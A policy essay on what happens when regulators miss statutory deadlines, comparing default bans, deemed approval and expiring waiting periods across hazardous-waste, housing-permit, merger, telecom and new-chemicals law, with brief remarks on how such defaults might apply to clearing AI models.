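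The ruling also created a new problem, because striking down a rule could bring the statutory ban back. At the request of industry groups, the court delayed the ruling's effect until January 1993. The EPA asked which parts of the rule the court had cancelled, but the judges would say only that they had cancelled nothing beyond what the opinion "expressly indicated". In May 1993 the agency adopted a narrow reading and issued replacement standards for some of the flammable and corrosive wastes, this time with limits on the toxic chemicals in them. Environmental groups replied that the court had cancelled more than the EPA admitted, so the ban already applied to diluted waste at many water-treatment plants and injection wells. The two sides settled that August on a schedule for new rules. The EPA had issued the original rule on its due date, but repairs took three years to begin and were still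 unfinished.

### Defaults other than a ban

A hammer can also put a working set of rules into force. The 1984 Act did this for small producers of hazardous waste, such as dry cleaners and gas stations. If the EPA had not written standards for these businesses by 31 March 1986, they would have to send their waste to a regulated site with a tracking form, keep copies for up to three years, and report shipments that went missing. Rosbe and Gulley put the number of businesses affected at more than 130,000. The default did not require any business to close, so it was fairly safe to leave in place if the agency was slow.

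The 1990 food-label hammer, in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, used the FDA's own proposed rules as the default, so Congress did not have to design a label itself. Elizabeth Magill studied this hammer in 1995 and concluded, in a passage Lipton quotes, that it "strengthened the agency at each stage of the rulemaking process". This was probably because anyone who wanted a weaker rule, inside or outside the government, had to win the change before the deadline, or the FDA's draft would stand. Magill also found that the hammer could pull staff away from other work and made the timetable inflexible.

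This design works only if the legislature trusts the agency to write a serious draft. An agency that opposed the law could propose a weak draft and let the deadline pass. An agency that liked its draft would also have a reason to miss the deadline, because it would then avoid having to answer the public's comments. Congress could hardly have used this design for hazardous waste in 1984, because it distrusted the agency, including its drafts.

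Section 112(j) of the Clean Air Act, also from 1990, replaces a missing national rule with limits set plant by plant. The EPA had to set limits on toxic air pollution for each industry by a scheduled date. If it is more than 18 months late for an industry, each large plant in that industry must apply for a permit with its own limits. The permitting authority, usually a state agency, must set those limits at the level it believes the EPA's rule would have required.

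Section 112(j) requires less of Congress than the waste hammers did, because legislators do not have to know the right limit for any industry. Companies still have a reason to want the national rule, since a permit means paperwork, uncertainty, and perhaps stricter limits than a competitor gets in the next state. But state officials must answer, plant by plant, the question that the EPA could not answer in time. Transferring the decision along with a duty to make it can work only where the second body has enough expertise. If the EPA was late because the evidence did not exist, the states would not have it either.

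### Do hammers keep rules out of court?

Lipton thinks the older debate about hammers paid too much attention to late agencies, and that the main danger to a new rule is now a lawsuit. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a new company challenge a Federal Reserve rule from 2011, which in practice removed the time limit on such suits. A strict default makes suing riskier, because a trade association that defeats the rule could leave its own members worse off. Lipton adds that some members may prefer the rule to the default, which makes it harder for the group to agree to sue. A judge also can't treat cancelling the rule as a neutral return to the way things were.

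Lipton's main example is the Dodd-Frank mortgage rules, which the industry later defended. When a Supreme Court case threatened the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's existence, mortgage trade groups urged the justices to preserve the rules and warned of "catastrophic consequences" if they fell. By contrast, Dodd-Frank also ordered regulators to write rules on bankers' pay within nine months but set no default, and regulators have never finished the rules. Lipton mentions artificial intelligence only in passing and proposes no default for it.

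The hazardous-waste record fits only part of this argument. Lawsuits followed the solvents rule, the California-list rule, the deep-well rules and the May 1990 rule. Many came from environmental groups and waste-treatment companies, which welcomed stricter rules and were not threatened by a total ban. A strict default takes away the regulated industry's reason to sue, but anyone who prefers the default can sue without risking a worse outcome. Lipton encourages public-interest groups to challenge existing rules that are laxer than the statute behind them.

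The hammer did change how industry behaved in court. In 1992, industry groups asked the judges to delay a ruling against the EPA because they could have lost their landfills if the rule was struck down. Under an ordinary statute, a trade association would usually welcome the end of a rule. The waste cases therefore support a narrower version of Lipton's claim, in which a strict default gives the regulated industry a reason to keep some rule in place.

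### When a crude default is worse than a late rule

Lipton concedes that a hammer can be "a blunt instrument", but argues that Congress can settle for a crude default, such as a single number, because the agency can replace it and usually will. That is reassuring only if the agency is able and willing to act. A hostile administration can decline to write a better rule, and a court can strike one down. Under Lipton's approach, the default returns whenever that happens, so the public could live under it for years. Legislators should choose a default they could tolerate for that long.

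For hazardous waste, a rough calculation suggests that even a crude ban was better than waiting. At the prices the disposal company gave, sending a ton to an incinerator instead of a landfill cost about $240 to $380 extra. The EPA estimated the cost of improper disposal and later clean-up at more than $2,000 a ton. Even at $380 extra, the ban saved money if more than about one buried ton in five would eventually have needed cleaning up. The EPA judged that 39 percent of the 8,000 active waste ponds it studied had a high potential to contaminate groundwater. The calculation also leaves out the harm to people who drink contaminated water.

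The calculation holds only if a company can find an incinerator. Rosbe and Gulley pointed out that incineration works only for organic compounds, capacity was limited, and the Act did nothing to speed up permits for new incinerators. The tougher rules would also push small businesses towards the same few sites. The ban was a reasonable default largely because Congress allowed postponements where capacity was lacking. Without them, a ban could have left companies with no legal option and a strong temptation to dump waste illegally.

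A crude default is harder to defend when the restricted activity does a lot of good and its harms are reversible. If the consumer bureau had missed its mortgage deadline, the statute's strict standards would have applied without the bureau's adjustments for small loans, which lenders had warned could become scarcer or more expensive. Some borrowers might then have been better off with a late rule than with the default.

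### Why the waste hammers worked

Congress could write the hazardous-waste default in advance because it knew which wastes worried it, could describe them by name or concentration, and knew that treatment was a safer alternative for most of them. A ban on burying them was simple to write and needed no further work from an agency. Many laws lack an equally simple default. Hill predicted in 1991 that hammers would be common in environmental law for some time, but the Congressional Research Service found in 2018 that Congress seldom used them. Lipton suspects that one of the biggest obstacles is getting legislators to agree on the default.

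The regulated industry also disliked the default enough to want a rule. Before 1984, each year of delay let companies go on burying waste for a few cents a pound. Under the hard hammer, they would have lost the use of landfills if the EPA was late, so Ottinger expected them to press it to finish quickly. The soft hammer threatened them much less because it let them keep using landfills with liners and a certificate, and the soft-hammer deadlines were the ones the EPA missed for some wastes.

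## Automatic clearance: deemed approval and expiring waiting periods

Automatic clearance reverses the pressure that the hazardous-waste hammers put on companies. An applicant that will be cleared on day 91 if the agency has not decided may prefer no decision, so the pressure to hurry falls on the agency.

Deemed approval and waiting periods both let an activity go ahead if the agency doesn't respond in time, but they leave the applicant in different legal positions. Deemed approval gives the applicant the same right to proceed as an actual approval, and an agency that changes its mind generally has to revoke the permit as it would any other. Some AI bills would grant waivers from existing rules this way. When a waiting period ends, as under US chemicals law until 2016, the applicant can proceed without an approval, and the agency can still act later.

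An AI developer may release its model on day 91 under either deemed approval or an expired waiting period. The two differ if the regulator concludes on day 200 that the model is dangerous. Under deemed approval, the developer could cite its permit in response, but after a waiting period it would have no permit to cite.

### A permit from silence

California's Permit Streamlining Act of 1977 applies deemed approval to building projects. If a city or county doesn't say in writing within 30 days whether an application is complete, the application counts as complete, according to California HCD's *Portions of the Permit Streamlining Act* (2026), a fact sheet from the state housing department. The agency also has a deadline to decide on the project, generally counted from the end of its environmental review. It has 60 days if it finds the project exempt from that review, or usually 90 days if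 a housing project needed a full environmental report. If it misses that deadline, "the failure to act shall be deemed approval of the permit application", according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 65956*.

The original Act did not require notice to neighbours for automatic approval. *Mahon v. County of San Mateo*, a 2006 California Court of Appeal decision, describes how that changed. In a 1986 case, the city of Ojai, which had failed to act on a developer's applications, argued that automatic approval was unconstitutional because neighbours had received no notice or hearing. An appeals court refused to let the city use its own failure to notify people to avoid the deadline. The next year, the legislature made public notice a condition of deemed approval. In 1989, another appeals court ruled on an application filed under the older text and held the Act unconstitutional insofar as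 it approved projects without notice and a hearing for affected landowners.

The legislature also let applicants meet the notice condition themselves. Under an older version of the Act, a copy of which is kept by Sierra County, an applicant facing a late agency could give it seven days' warning and then send out the public notice. The notice had to state that the project would be deemed approved if the agency did not act within 60 days. An agency could therefore hardly lose the chance to decide through an oversight, and neighbours had a last opportunity to object.

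Applicants also had trouble with the condition. Thomas Mahon applied in February 1999 to build houses on two adjacent lots in the coastal town of Montara. The county missed its 60-day deadline, and neighbours complained that the houses were too big. In February 2004, Mahon's lawyer told the county that both houses already had automatic approval. The court disagreed, because the county's notices had described the houses without warning that they would be approved if the county did not act in time. It thought the condition placed a small burden on applicants compared with the benefit of an automatic permit. But applicants rarely used the process because it was so uncertain and cumbersome, according to the law firm Cox Castle's *Reducing Red Tape* (2025).

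### California's 2025 reform

On 30 June 2025, California removed the notice condition through a budget bill, AB 130. If an agency misses its deadline, approval is now automatic, with no warning and no extra 60 days to decide.

The change matters less for projects that need a full environmental review. Cox Castle points out that an agency usually approves the environmental report at the same meeting at which it decides on the project, so the clock does not start until the decision is made. The change matters more for two other groups of projects. For city housing that qualifies for a new exemption from environmental review, an agency must decide within 30 days of finishing consultation with Native American tribes. For "ministerial" projects, where officials only check a plan against fixed standards, they must decide within 60 days of a complete application.

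The legislature had to fix the 30-day deadline within months. As Holland & Knight's *California's 2026 Housing Laws* (2025) explains, a city could have reached the deadline before it finished checking whether a project met the city's standards. It would then have had to refuse the project without completing its review or let the law approve it. A second bill, SB 158, now counts the 30 days from whichever of two steps ends later.

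The new text is also close to the 1977 version that the court found partly unconstitutional. The Act still requires agencies to notify the public where other laws require it, and an applicant can sue to make them do so, but approval no longer depends on that notice. The objection is weaker for ministerial projects, because a hearing can change little when officials have no discretion. But officials would usually have to use judgment when deciding whether an AI model is above a capability threshold, so the objection is stronger there.

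A Santa Barbara dispute that began before the reform shows how neighbours can lose an appeal when a city misses its deadlines. In January 2025 the city's planning commission was due to resume a hearing on an appeal by Rose Wills and Michael Marzolla against a large new house next door. The applicant's lawyer wrote to the city on a Friday. The following Monday, three days before the hearing, the city attorney conceded that the city had missed the Act's deadlines and had held nine hearings when another law allowed five. The city cancelled the appeal and accepted the plans. According to the neighbours, the same commission had voted 7–0 in their favour on an earlier application, and nobody had warned the public that a deadline was near. The Santa Barbara Superior Court's *Tentative Ruling* (2025) denied their petition that November. Once the city had conceded that it was late, only the neighbours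 were left to argue that it wasn't, which suggests that an agency can end a dispute it is tired of by conceding that it missed a deadline.

Even after a deemed approval, a second body can sometimes review a project that the first never decided. On parts of the coast, opponents can appeal a local permit to the California Coastal Commission, a state agency. Huckelbridge (2025), in *AB 130 and Coastal Commission Appeals When Projects Are Deemed Approved*, reminded local officials that this right remains after the reform. They must report a deemed approval to the commission within seven days, and the Act's deadlines do not apply to the appeal.

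California also uses a milder default for some late decisions. Another 2025 law, AB 301, covers the permits builders need after a project wins planning approval. If a state agency is late with one of these permits, it is deemed approved (Kassouni Law, 2026). If a city or county is late, it violates the state's main housing law, which gives the builder grounds to sue. A bill described in an analysis by the California Assembly Housing and Community Development Committee would keep this split but extend both penalties to breaches of the review process.

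### Merger waiting periods

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and then wait. Under the U.S. Code (2017), the wait normally starts when both agencies have both companies' filings and ends on the 30th day. The agencies can end it early. Before it expires, either agency can demand more documents, which usually extends the wait until 30 days after the companies supply them. Only a court can extend it further.

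Under this design, a company that takes six months to produce its documents delays only its own merger, and the agency still gets its 30 days. Companies that close a deal early face civil penalties, now up to $54,540 a day according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026).

If the waiting period ends and the agencies have done nothing, the companies may merge, but they receive no clearance. The Act provides that the agencies' inaction "shall not bar any proceeding" against the deal under other laws, at any time. The government can therefore let a merger through and sue to break it up years later.

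That power is hard to use. The FTC investigated Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and let it go ahead. In December 2020 it sued to undo the deal, and in November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the agency, partly because the market had changed so much since 2012. If the FTC had won, the court could still have ordered the company to sell Instagram. Delay would limit an AI regulator even more if the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because nobody can recall every downloaded copy.

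The European Union also makes merging companies wait. The European Commission has 25 working days, or 35 in some cases, for a first look at a merger. If it opens an in-depth investigation, it has another 90 working days, which it can extend within limits. If the Commission misses either deadline, Article 10(6) of the EU Merger Regulation treats the merger as though the Commission had declared it compatible with the common market. The merger then has the legal status of an approved one, whereas an American company whose waiting period runs out can go ahead only at its own risk.

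The Commission has protected itself partly by moving work to a stage with no deadline. Companies usually discuss a merger with its staff before filing, sometimes for months, and staff can ask for more information before they treat a filing as complete. The 25 days may therefore cover only the last part of a much longer review.

### The Verizon petition

The best-known American dispute over deemed approval concerned telephone law. Since 1996, a telecommunications company has been able to petition the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to stop applying a rule that competition has made unnecessary. If the FCC does not deny the petition within a year, or within 90 more days if it extends the deadline, the petition "shall be deemed granted".

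Verizon filed such a petition on 20 December 2004. It asked the FCC to lift the "common carrier" rules, which include duties to serve customers on fair terms, from broadband lines it sold mainly to businesses. The FCC used its extension to move the deadline to 19 March 2006, according to a notice reproduced in Light Reading's *Verizon Gets FCC Relief*. Verizon amended the petition twice in the final six weeks.

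The FCC normally has five members, but one seat had been empty since the previous year. President Bush had nominated Robert McDowell to fill it, and a Senate committee sent his name to the full Senate on 16 March, three days before the deadline. The Senate left for a week's recess without voting, as RCR Wireless News' *FCC inaction frees Verizon's wired broadband service from common-carrier rules* reported. The commission's two Republicans and two Democrats split evenly over a draft order that would have granted part of the petition and denied the rest. The commission issued no order by the deadline, so the whole petition took effect.

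No commissioner had voted for that result. Two had supported a partial grant, and the other two had opposed even that. Michael Copps, one of the Democrats, complained that "we provide industry the pen", according to InternetNews' *Verizon's Broadband Regulatory Relief*. The Republican chairman, Kevin Martin, welcomed the outcome as consistent with the FCC's policy of encouraging investment, but acknowledged that a majority had not explicitly approved it.

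It wasn't even clear which rules had stopped applying. An ordinary order would have listed them, but the only guide was Verizon's own petition, as amended. The Democrats worried that the company might no longer have duties on wiretapping and access for disabled people. Verizon said it would keep paying into the fund that subsidizes telephone service.

In July 2006, AT&T asked the FCC for relief comparable to Verizon's, and this time the FCC issued a decision. By then, in October 2007, McDowell had taken his seat and the vote was 3–2. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2007) freed AT&T's broadband services from many of the rules for dominant carriers, but kept the company's duties on emergency calls, customer privacy and universal service. It denied the rest of the request. AT&T therefore got less than it had asked for, even from a majority that favoured deregulation, whereas Verizon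 had got everything in its petition because the FCC did not rule on it.

### No reasons and no appeal

Rival carriers, a trade association and New Jersey's advocate for utility customers challenged the Verizon outcome in court. They argued that the petition had failed because a tied vote leaves things as they were. They also argued that if it had succeeded, the court should strike down the grant because the FCC had acted without giving reasons.

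The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007). American courts can review an agency's orders and other actions, but the FCC "did nothing, which is why the 'deemed granted' provision kicked in". Judge Randolph wrote that Congress, not the commission, had granted the petition. The tie vote was only the act of four individuals, and the press release just reported the result.

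Randolph also asked what the court could have reviewed. Judges normally examine an agency's reasoning and will send a decision back if the reasons are bad, even when the result is right, but a default comes with no reasons. The challengers suggested using the joint statement of the two commissioners who had supported the draft. Those two had not wanted to grant the whole petition, however, so their statement could not explain why it was granted in full by default.

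The challengers warned that the FCC could now approve any petition without judicial review by letting the deadline pass. The court replied that Congress had designed the system that way and that there was no sign of bad faith. It also admitted that it might be giving up jurisdiction over the hardest cases, which are the most likely to divide a commission evenly.

The ruling gives half of an evenly divided commission the unusual power to get a petition approved just by blocking a denial. Two members of four can do this without persuading anyone or writing an opinion that could survive in court. An opponent who would have had a good case against a badly reasoned approval has no case when the petition succeeds because the commission didn't act.

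In October 2007, two senior House Democrats, John Dingell and Ed Markey, introduced a bill to delete the "deemed granted" wording, according to eWeek's *Court Backs FCC in Verizon Broadband Ruling*. Their statement after the court ruled, *Dingell, Markey on D.C. Circuit Court Decision to Deny Verizon Forbearance Appeal* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2007), also called for written opinions. The bill did not become law. In 2009 the FCC instead began requiring each petition to be complete when filed and to state exactly which relief the company wanted, so people can at least tell what has changed if a petition succeeds by default.

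Congress went further for electricity rates. The 2018 law that opened FERC's tied votes to challenge treats a tie as an order accepting the rate and requires each commissioner to put a written explanation on the record. The Third Circuit's *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023) was the first appeal under that provision. It concerned new rules that had taken effect by default in 2021 for an electricity market serving about 50 million people. The court applied the same standards it applies to ordinary orders, considered the commissioners' statements, and upheld the rules.

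The 2018 law does not cover a commission that lets the 60 days pass for reasons other than a tied vote or a missing quorum. An AI regulator with a single director could never have a tied vote, so it would need a broader rule that treats any clearance by default as a decision and requires the regulator to publish what it knew.

### What legislators exempt

The EU's Services Directive of 2006 makes deemed approval the general rule for permits in many businesses, such as shops, hotels and builders. Article 13 requires an authority to set a reasonable period for its decision and publish it in advance. The period starts once the applicant has supplied all the documents, and the authority can extend it once, for a limited time and with reasons. If the authority has not answered by the end of the period, Article 13(4) treats the permit as granted.

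A country can choose a different outcome where "overriding reasons relating to the public interest" justify it, including the legitimate interests of third parties. The directive defines these reasons broadly, and they include public safety, public health, consumer protection and the environment. The directive doesn't cover several sectors, among them banking, healthcare, transport and gambling.

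National laws follow a similar pattern. Spain generally treats an agency's silence as consent, but not for activities that could damage the environment or requests that would hand public property to the applicant. France reversed its old rule in 2013, so two months of silence now generally counts as consent. Silence still counts as refusal for most requests for money, and where automatic consent would endanger national security or public order. These exceptions mostly protect people other than the applicant, or public resources that would be hard to recover.

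Some laws require an official to examine the evidence, and a default decision does not meet that requirement. In 2001 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not rely on tacit decisions for permits under several European laws on waste, pollution and environmental assessment, because those laws required authorities to examine each application individually. The ruling applied to tacit refusals as well as tacit approvals.

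American drug law once used automatic clearance. Under a 1938 statute, a company could generally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Without her objections, the drug would have cleared automatically. By the end of 1961, doctors in Europe and Australia had linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress replaced automatic clearance with a requirement that the FDA approve a drug before anyone could sell it.

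### The case for automatic clearance

Supporters point out that an agency loses little by taking another six months, while the applicant keeps paying interest on its loans. *Time's up*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a deadline without consequences is only a guideline, and that an agency will rearrange its work to meet a deadline that has consequences. *Permit Approval Time Limit One Pager* (2025), from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, cites a study from Washington state in which each week of waiting for a permit added $1,100 to the price of a house. The average delay added $31,375, which implies a wait of about 28 weeks.

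The burden is heaviest for small applicants. A large developer can carry a loan for another year or hire lawyers to force a decision, but a family building one house may have to give up. Automatic approval in principle gives them a permit without a lawsuit. But as Mahon's case shows, an applicant may still have to sue if the agency denies that the deadline has passed. A bank may also hesitate to lend against a permit the agency never issued.

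Automatic approval also prevents refusal by delay, because an agency that dislikes a project has to put its objection in writing and defend it. Technology Liberation Front's *Forbearance What Congress Intended* (2007) defended the Verizon outcome on similar grounds, arguing that the FCC takes years to do anything new or controversial. This is a good argument for making an agency explain a refusal, but the Verizon case shows that the same rule lets an agency approve without explanation, which matters more if the activity could seriously harm other people.

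There is little evidence that automatic approval speeds up permits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute acknowledges this and relies on research about other deadlines. One body of work found that federal courts resolve cases faster when they face stronger expectations about timing. Another study found that deadlines make agencies more likely to finish rules on time. Neither tested a rule that approves an application when the deadline passes. The Washington figures measure the cost of waiting, but not how much automatic approval would shorten the wait. California's long experience with the Act provides little evidence because applicants rarely used the remedy before 2025.

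### Refusals to beat the clock

An agency about to lose its power to decide can also refuse the application. The Competitive Enterprise Institute calls this "denial by deadline" and warns that it will happen if the time allowed is too short for a complicated application. Small towns with few staff are especially prone to it. California's Act makes these refusals easy to justify by letting an agency turn down an application for lack of adequate information. The state's refusals "without prejudice" under section 401 served a similar purpose.

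Supporters and critics both expect defensive refusals, but neither the think tank nor the advocacy group gives a count. They would be hard to count, because an agency that refuses on the last day may have used all its time and found a real problem. A better test would be how often applicants who were refused near the deadline later win approval for much the same project. If many do, the agency probably refused them to buy time.

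The same thing could happen with an AI threshold. Suppose the regulator has finished half its tests on day 89, and the model will be cleared automatically the next day if the regulator hasn't decided. A cautious regulator would find the model above the threshold on whatever evidence it had. The legal default would be clearance, but the models hardest to test would end up restricted. Their developers could appeal, and the regulator would have to defend a finding it had made mainly to avoid losing its power to decide.

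Merger law gives agencies less reason to oppose a deal just to keep their options open. If the FTC is unsure on day 29, it can extend the wait by asking for more documents. If it is still unsure when the wait ends, it can let the companies merge and keep the right to sue. That right is worth much less, however, when the harm would be hard to undo.

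## New chemicals: a law that reversed its default in 2016

Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers chemicals new to the American market, has used both a waiting period and an affirmative determination. Until June 2016, a manufacturer could start production once the EPA's review period had run out. Since then, it has had to wait for the agency's decision, however late. The agency and the basic 90-day deadline stayed the same, so section 5 is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of changing the default outcome.

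### When silence let production begin

Under the old text, preserved in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2011), a manufacturer had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before production. The EPA could extend this period by up to 90 days for good cause. The company had to submit the safety data it already held but generally did not have to generate new data. If the EPA did nothing in that time, production could begin, and for most new chemicals the agency did not have to publish its reasons for not acting.

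Stopping a chemical took more work. If the EPA lacked the evidence to judge a chemical that might be dangerous, it could propose an order to limit or ban it, but no later than 45 days before the review period ended. In a 90-day review, that left about 45 days to build a case from whatever data the company already had. If the manufacturer objected within 30 days, the order did not take effect, and the EPA had to ask a federal court for an injunction unless the objections persuaded it to drop the order.

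The EPA seldom imposed an order. In fiscal years 2013 to 2015, companies filed 1,883 premanufacture notices, the standard filing for a new chemical, according to the EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. The agency issued 98 consent orders, in which a company accepts restrictions. Companies withdrew another 171 notices when they expected the EPA to act. The EPA also issued 383 rules requiring companies to notify it before using a reviewed chemical in certain new ways.

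The EPA later estimated that it had made formal decisions on about 20 percent of submissions. Staff could also review a chemical, find no problem and let the period expire without a formal decision. But the agency did not widely share its findings, according to the law-firm article *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*. Outsiders therefore could not easily tell whether staff had found no problem with a chemical or had not reviewed it in time.

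### The new default

The Lautenberg Act, which rewrote much of the 1976 law, took effect when President Obama signed it on 22 June 2016. Under the current U.S. Code, the EPA must make one of three findings on every notice:

- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and the EPA must restrict or ban it.
- The evidence is insufficient, the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or people or the environment will be exposed to large amounts of it. The EPA must issue an order, and the company may produce the chemical only on the order's terms.
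- The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, and production may start at once.

A manufacturer can no longer block an order by objecting to it. If the EPA makes no finding in time, the company must keep waiting. The agency must still make a decision, and it must refund the company's fee unless it certifies that the company withheld required information or otherwise unduly delayed the review.

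Congress provided no transition period. The agency had several hundred chemicals under review when the law changed and was receiving about 1,000 submissions of all kinds each year, according to an EPA progress report (2016). It decided that the pending chemicals also needed a finding and restarted 334 reviews. By January 2017, about 600 submissions were in the queue.

### How long reviews take

The fullest figures come from *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The table groups premanufacture notices by the year the EPA finished reviewing them. The last column gives the share of chemicals that companies could make only under restrictions or after more testing.

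| Year | Reviews finished | Finished within 90 days | Took more than 180 days | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 7% | 53% | 88% |
| 2018 | 207 | 3% | 89% | 73% |
| 2019 | 292 | 14% | 69% | 18% |
| 2020 | 237 | 8% | 70% | 45% |
| 2021 | 85 | 6% | 71% | 58% |
| 2022 (to 16 May) | 20 | 0% | 90% | 80% |

These figures leave out reviews that were still open. As of May 2022, the EPA had not finished 10 percent of the reviews from 2018 and 27 percent of those from 2020. No comparable on-time rate exists for the years before 2016, because companies did not then need a decision to go ahead.

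The share of restricted chemicals fell from 88 percent to 18 percent in two years under the same statute, so the default can't explain the change. Part of the drop may come from how GAO classified the chemicals. Its "without restrictions" group includes chemicals for which the EPA wrote a separate rule on new uses, so some of the chemicals cleared in 2019 still had limits. From June 2016 to May 2022, the EPA restricted 56 percent of the chemicals it finished reviewing and permanently banned none.

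The EPA can still decide on time under the new default. Companies that want to sell genetically modified microorganisms for industrial uses must also notify the agency under section 5 and wait for a finding. The EPA finished 97 percent of those reviews within 90 days in 2021, and at least 62 percent in every year GAO covered. There were far fewer of these reviews, and all but one ended without restrictions, so they were probably easier. But they show that the EPA can make affirmative determinations on time when it has a manageable number of cases.

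The backlog of chemicals was still large in 2026. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, counted 571 pending section 5 submissions on 1 June, down from 584 in January. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, counted 453 chemicals under review on 28 May. Of these, 416 had been under review for more than 90 days and 307 for more than a year. The council's total is smaller, probably because it concentrates on premanufacture notices.

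The EPA also rarely clears a chemical outright. In roughly the first half of 2026, it found 11 chemicals and two microorganisms unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, according to Beveridge & Diamond. Every other completed review led to a finding that required an order.

### Suspended clocks and refunded fees

The EPA says it has missed almost no deadlines. Its regulations let a company voluntarily suspend the review period, and the agency told GAO that it had obtained suspensions in almost all the cases that ran past 90 days. It searched its records from June 2016 to July 2022 for late decisions without a suspension and found 22, which it attributed to data-entry errors. All but two were late by a week or less.

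A company has good reason to agree to a delay, because if it refuses, the EPA can find the evidence insufficient and restrict the chemical. Agreeing gives the company time to send more data and hope for better terms. The EPA can also formally extend a review by up to 90 days, but it must publish its reasons, which the company can challenge in court. By early 2023, the EPA had used this power only once since the reform, after the government shutdown of 2018–19.

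The suspensions also weaken the refund, because the EPA owes nothing while the clock is stopped, even if the review takes two years.

The refund would be a weak penalty even without suspensions. The EPA set the standard fee at $37,000 in 2024. The American Chemistry Council says producers commit hundreds of millions of dollars to plants and supply contracts before the EPA decides, so getting the fee back would do little for a company that had lost a year of sales. Refunds also take money from the programme, and the EPA attributes the programme's delays to a lack of money.

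Even this penalty depends on Congress renewing the EPA's power to charge fees. A stopgap budget law extended that power to 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). If the power lapses, companies filing new notices will pay no fee, so the EPA will have nothing to refund them if it is late.

### Staff, process and incomplete notices

The EPA mainly blames a shortage of staff. The office that reviews both new and existing chemicals had about 300 full-time positions in 2018 and 305 in 2022, when it estimated it needed 374. In June 2022, its new-chemicals division had two human health assessors, the specialists who judge whether a chemical could make people ill. An earlier reorganization had moved about 15 percent of the new-chemicals staff to work on existing chemicals. The agency estimated the programme had half the resources it needed.

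Companies cause some of the delay. The EPA studied 94 reviews in which a company sent information late and staff had to redo part of the risk assessment. In some reviews this happened several times, adding months. But companies were not always to blame for sending too little, because the EPA's rules did not make clear what data a notice should contain. The EPA amended those rules in December 2024.

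GAO has emphasized management more. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) reported that a second GAO review faulted the EPA for having no standardized review process. The EPA had drafted an improvement plan in 2024, but GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety If Better Managed* found that the agency had not consulted manufacturers or identified the resources the plan would need. The explanations are compatible, since a small staff without a standard method will probably redo more work. But more money alone may not bring reviews down to 90 days.

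### What else changed in 2016

Congress also added to the EPA's workload when it changed the default. The agency went from deciding on about one in five submissions to deciding on all of them, with much the same budget and staff. It also received new deadlines for evaluating chemicals already on the market. Reviews would probably have slowed even if companies could still start production when the review period ran out.

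The standard of review also became stricter. The EPA must now ignore costs when it judges a risk, and must consider groups who may be more exposed or more easily harmed, such as workers and children. It must also issue an order when evidence is lacking, whereas before it could choose whether to propose one. The stricter standard alone would raise the share of restricted chemicals, so the 56 percent restricted since 2016 is not an estimate of how many chemicals the EPA missed under the old law.

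Congress also let the EPA charge companies up to a quarter of the cost of running the Act. The EPA says its 2018 fee rule brought in only about 13 percent of the estimated cost, and that the estimate was too low. According to the American Chemistry Council, companies submitted fewer new chemicals after the reform, and submissions in 2025 were still well below the 2016 level despite a small rise. The trade group blames uncertainty about review times, but higher fees and the stricter standard could also have put companies off.

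The comparison is more informative about who bears the burden of a slow review. Under the old law, an understaffed EPA would have had at most 180 days to restrict a chemical before production could begin, unless the company agreed to wait. Since 2016, the company has had to wait, and the agency has been able to take years without losing any of its power over the chemical.

### What each side concludes

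Industry groups argue that the delays keep useful products off the market, push research abroad and can harm health. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so a late review keeps people exposed to an older, less safe chemical. The head of the EPA's chemicals office partly agreed in 2022, telling a Senate committee that delays had held up new chemicals, some of which companies design to replace riskier ones.

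"Sometimes" is a much weaker claim than "typically". To test the industry's version, someone would have to compare the delayed chemicals with the products they were meant to replace, and neither GAO nor the trade group has done so. Nor does every delayed notice represent a lost product. Before the reform, companies filed around 600 premanufacture notices a year but told the EPA that they had started producing roughly 400 new chemicals a year.

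Companies can also ask for an exemption, which is a faster route, if they will make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year. These requests account for more than half of all section 5 applications. The EPA is supposed to answer them within 30 days and often takes longer, but the worst delays still affect chemicals that companies want to produce in bulk, where a mistake could expose more people.

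Health and environmental groups give more weight to the period before 2016, when most chemicals reached the market without a formal finding that they were safe. One group told GAO that companies could shorten reviews by sending complete information at the start, and that speed is the wrong measure for a law meant to ensure a thorough evaluation. The pre-2016 record supports their complaint about procedure, but it does not show how many people were harmed or how many of those chemicals a full review would have caught.

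These groups also object to some of the EPA's approvals. In August 2026, two of them asked a federal appeals court to review the agency's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Under the old law, they might have had no approval to challenge, much like Verizon's rivals after the FCC's tied vote.

### Proposals in Congress

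In October 2025, Gary Palmer, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on the environment, said he expected a bill that would ensure new chemicals were approved on time. House Republicans released a draft in January 2026. The draft would make it harder for the EPA to ask for more review time, according to Borst's *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* (2026). At a hearing a week later, the two parties disagreed sharply over whether the changes would help or harm industry and public health, as Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law* (2026) reported.

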